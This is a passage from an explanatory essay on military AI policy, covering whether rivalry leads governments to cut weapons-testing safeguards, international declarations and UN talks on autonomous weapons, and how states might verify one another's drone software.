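Officials clearly cite rivals when they discuss autonomous weapons and drones. According to the Congressional Research Service, American defence officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Hegseth cited adversaries' drone production when he complained that the United States was slow. But it is much harder to show that a government removed a particular safeguard because a rival lacked it.

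The best evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon cut its testing office. But Hegseth mainly cited duplication, delay and cost, and he cut posts in every area of warfare. If his main reason had been fear of Chinese or Russian drones, cutting only where those countries were ahead would have made more sense. His counter-drone memorandum fits the competition argument better, because it speeds up approval in an area where enemies are improving quickly. Even there, he is responding to enemy drones and has not claimed that enemies test less.

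British ministers have pointed to rival states when resisting a treaty and asking for more flexibility. Neither position removes an existing safeguard, although both could make it easier to remove one later. There is no public record of Russia's or China's safeguards from before and after the competition intensified, so outsiders cannot tell whether either country has cut any.

Abiri thinks the argument about rivals persists because it is convenient for companies that want fewer rules and politicians who want a simple story. It could also be convenient for a programme manager who is frustrated with testers and finds it easier to cite China than to defend a missed deadline. One test would be whether officials restore safeguards after learning that a rival is further behind than they thought. If they don't, competition was probably not the main reason for cutting them.

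Competition could also weaken safeguards without anyone repealing a rule. Reviewers might accept 300 trials where they once wanted 3,000, or decide that new software does not "substantially" change a weapon. Such choices would be nearly invisible from outside, so the lack of proof that competition caused cuts to safeguards is only weak evidence that it didn't. Competition also does not affect every officer in the same way. Semafor reports that the American special operations commander told troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend, even as his government pushed for more autonomy.

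### What countries have agreed

If suspicion drives the race, governments might reduce that suspicion by promising one another to be careful. In November 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states by late November 2024. China and Russia were not among them, and the declaration is not legally binding.

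International summits on military AI have produced similar promises, but support has shrunk. About 60 countries endorsed a non-binding text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The main talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland,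 Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. On 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

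Under the new mandate, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, pointing out that in October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

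Britain joined the consensus, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Because Ukraine depends so heavily on drones, its position may mean that a government under great pressure to field weapons will still accept limits if they bind its enemy too, though Ukraine also had a diplomatic interest in siding with the majority.

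### Can anyone check a rival's software?

Even a binding treaty might do little if nobody can tell who is obeying it. An inspector can count missiles, but two identical-looking drones may differ only in whether their software has a search mode. A country could remove the mode before an inspection and restore it with an update an hour later. It could show the inspector its test results to prove it had been careful, but those results would also reveal which decoys fool its drones.

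A government may not know how its own forces used AI. According to Hehir, after reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If the force that carried out a strike cannot establish this from its own records, a foreign inspector is unlikely to be able to.

Cryptography could let inspectors check a country's drone software without reading it. The country would give them a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and inspectors could later check that the drones in a depot still matched it. But the fingerprint would not show that the software was well tested, or stop the country from loading a different version once a war began.

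Even imperfect verification can change a government's decision. In the table's last column, a country should field its drone now only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be doing the same. Suppose it puts that probability at 60 per cent, and then an inspection of the rival finds nothing wrong. If a country that is rushing passes inspection 50 per cent of the time and one that is testing always passes, the probability falls to 43 per cent and testing becomes the better choice. If software is so easy to hide that a rushing country passes 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 57 per cent, and the government should still field its drone. To change the decision in this example, inspections have to catch at least a third of the countries that are rushing.

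Physical limits would be easier to check than software. Inspectors can measure a warhead, count the bombs a drone carries and estimate its range from its battery. Restricting any of these would reduce the harm that bad software can do. Rivals could also exchange test methods while keeping the results secret, or warn one another about accidents, as Danzig proposed. Neither would prove that a rival was being careful, but a warning about a real fault would be hard to fake because the country giving it would have to reveal a weakness of its own.
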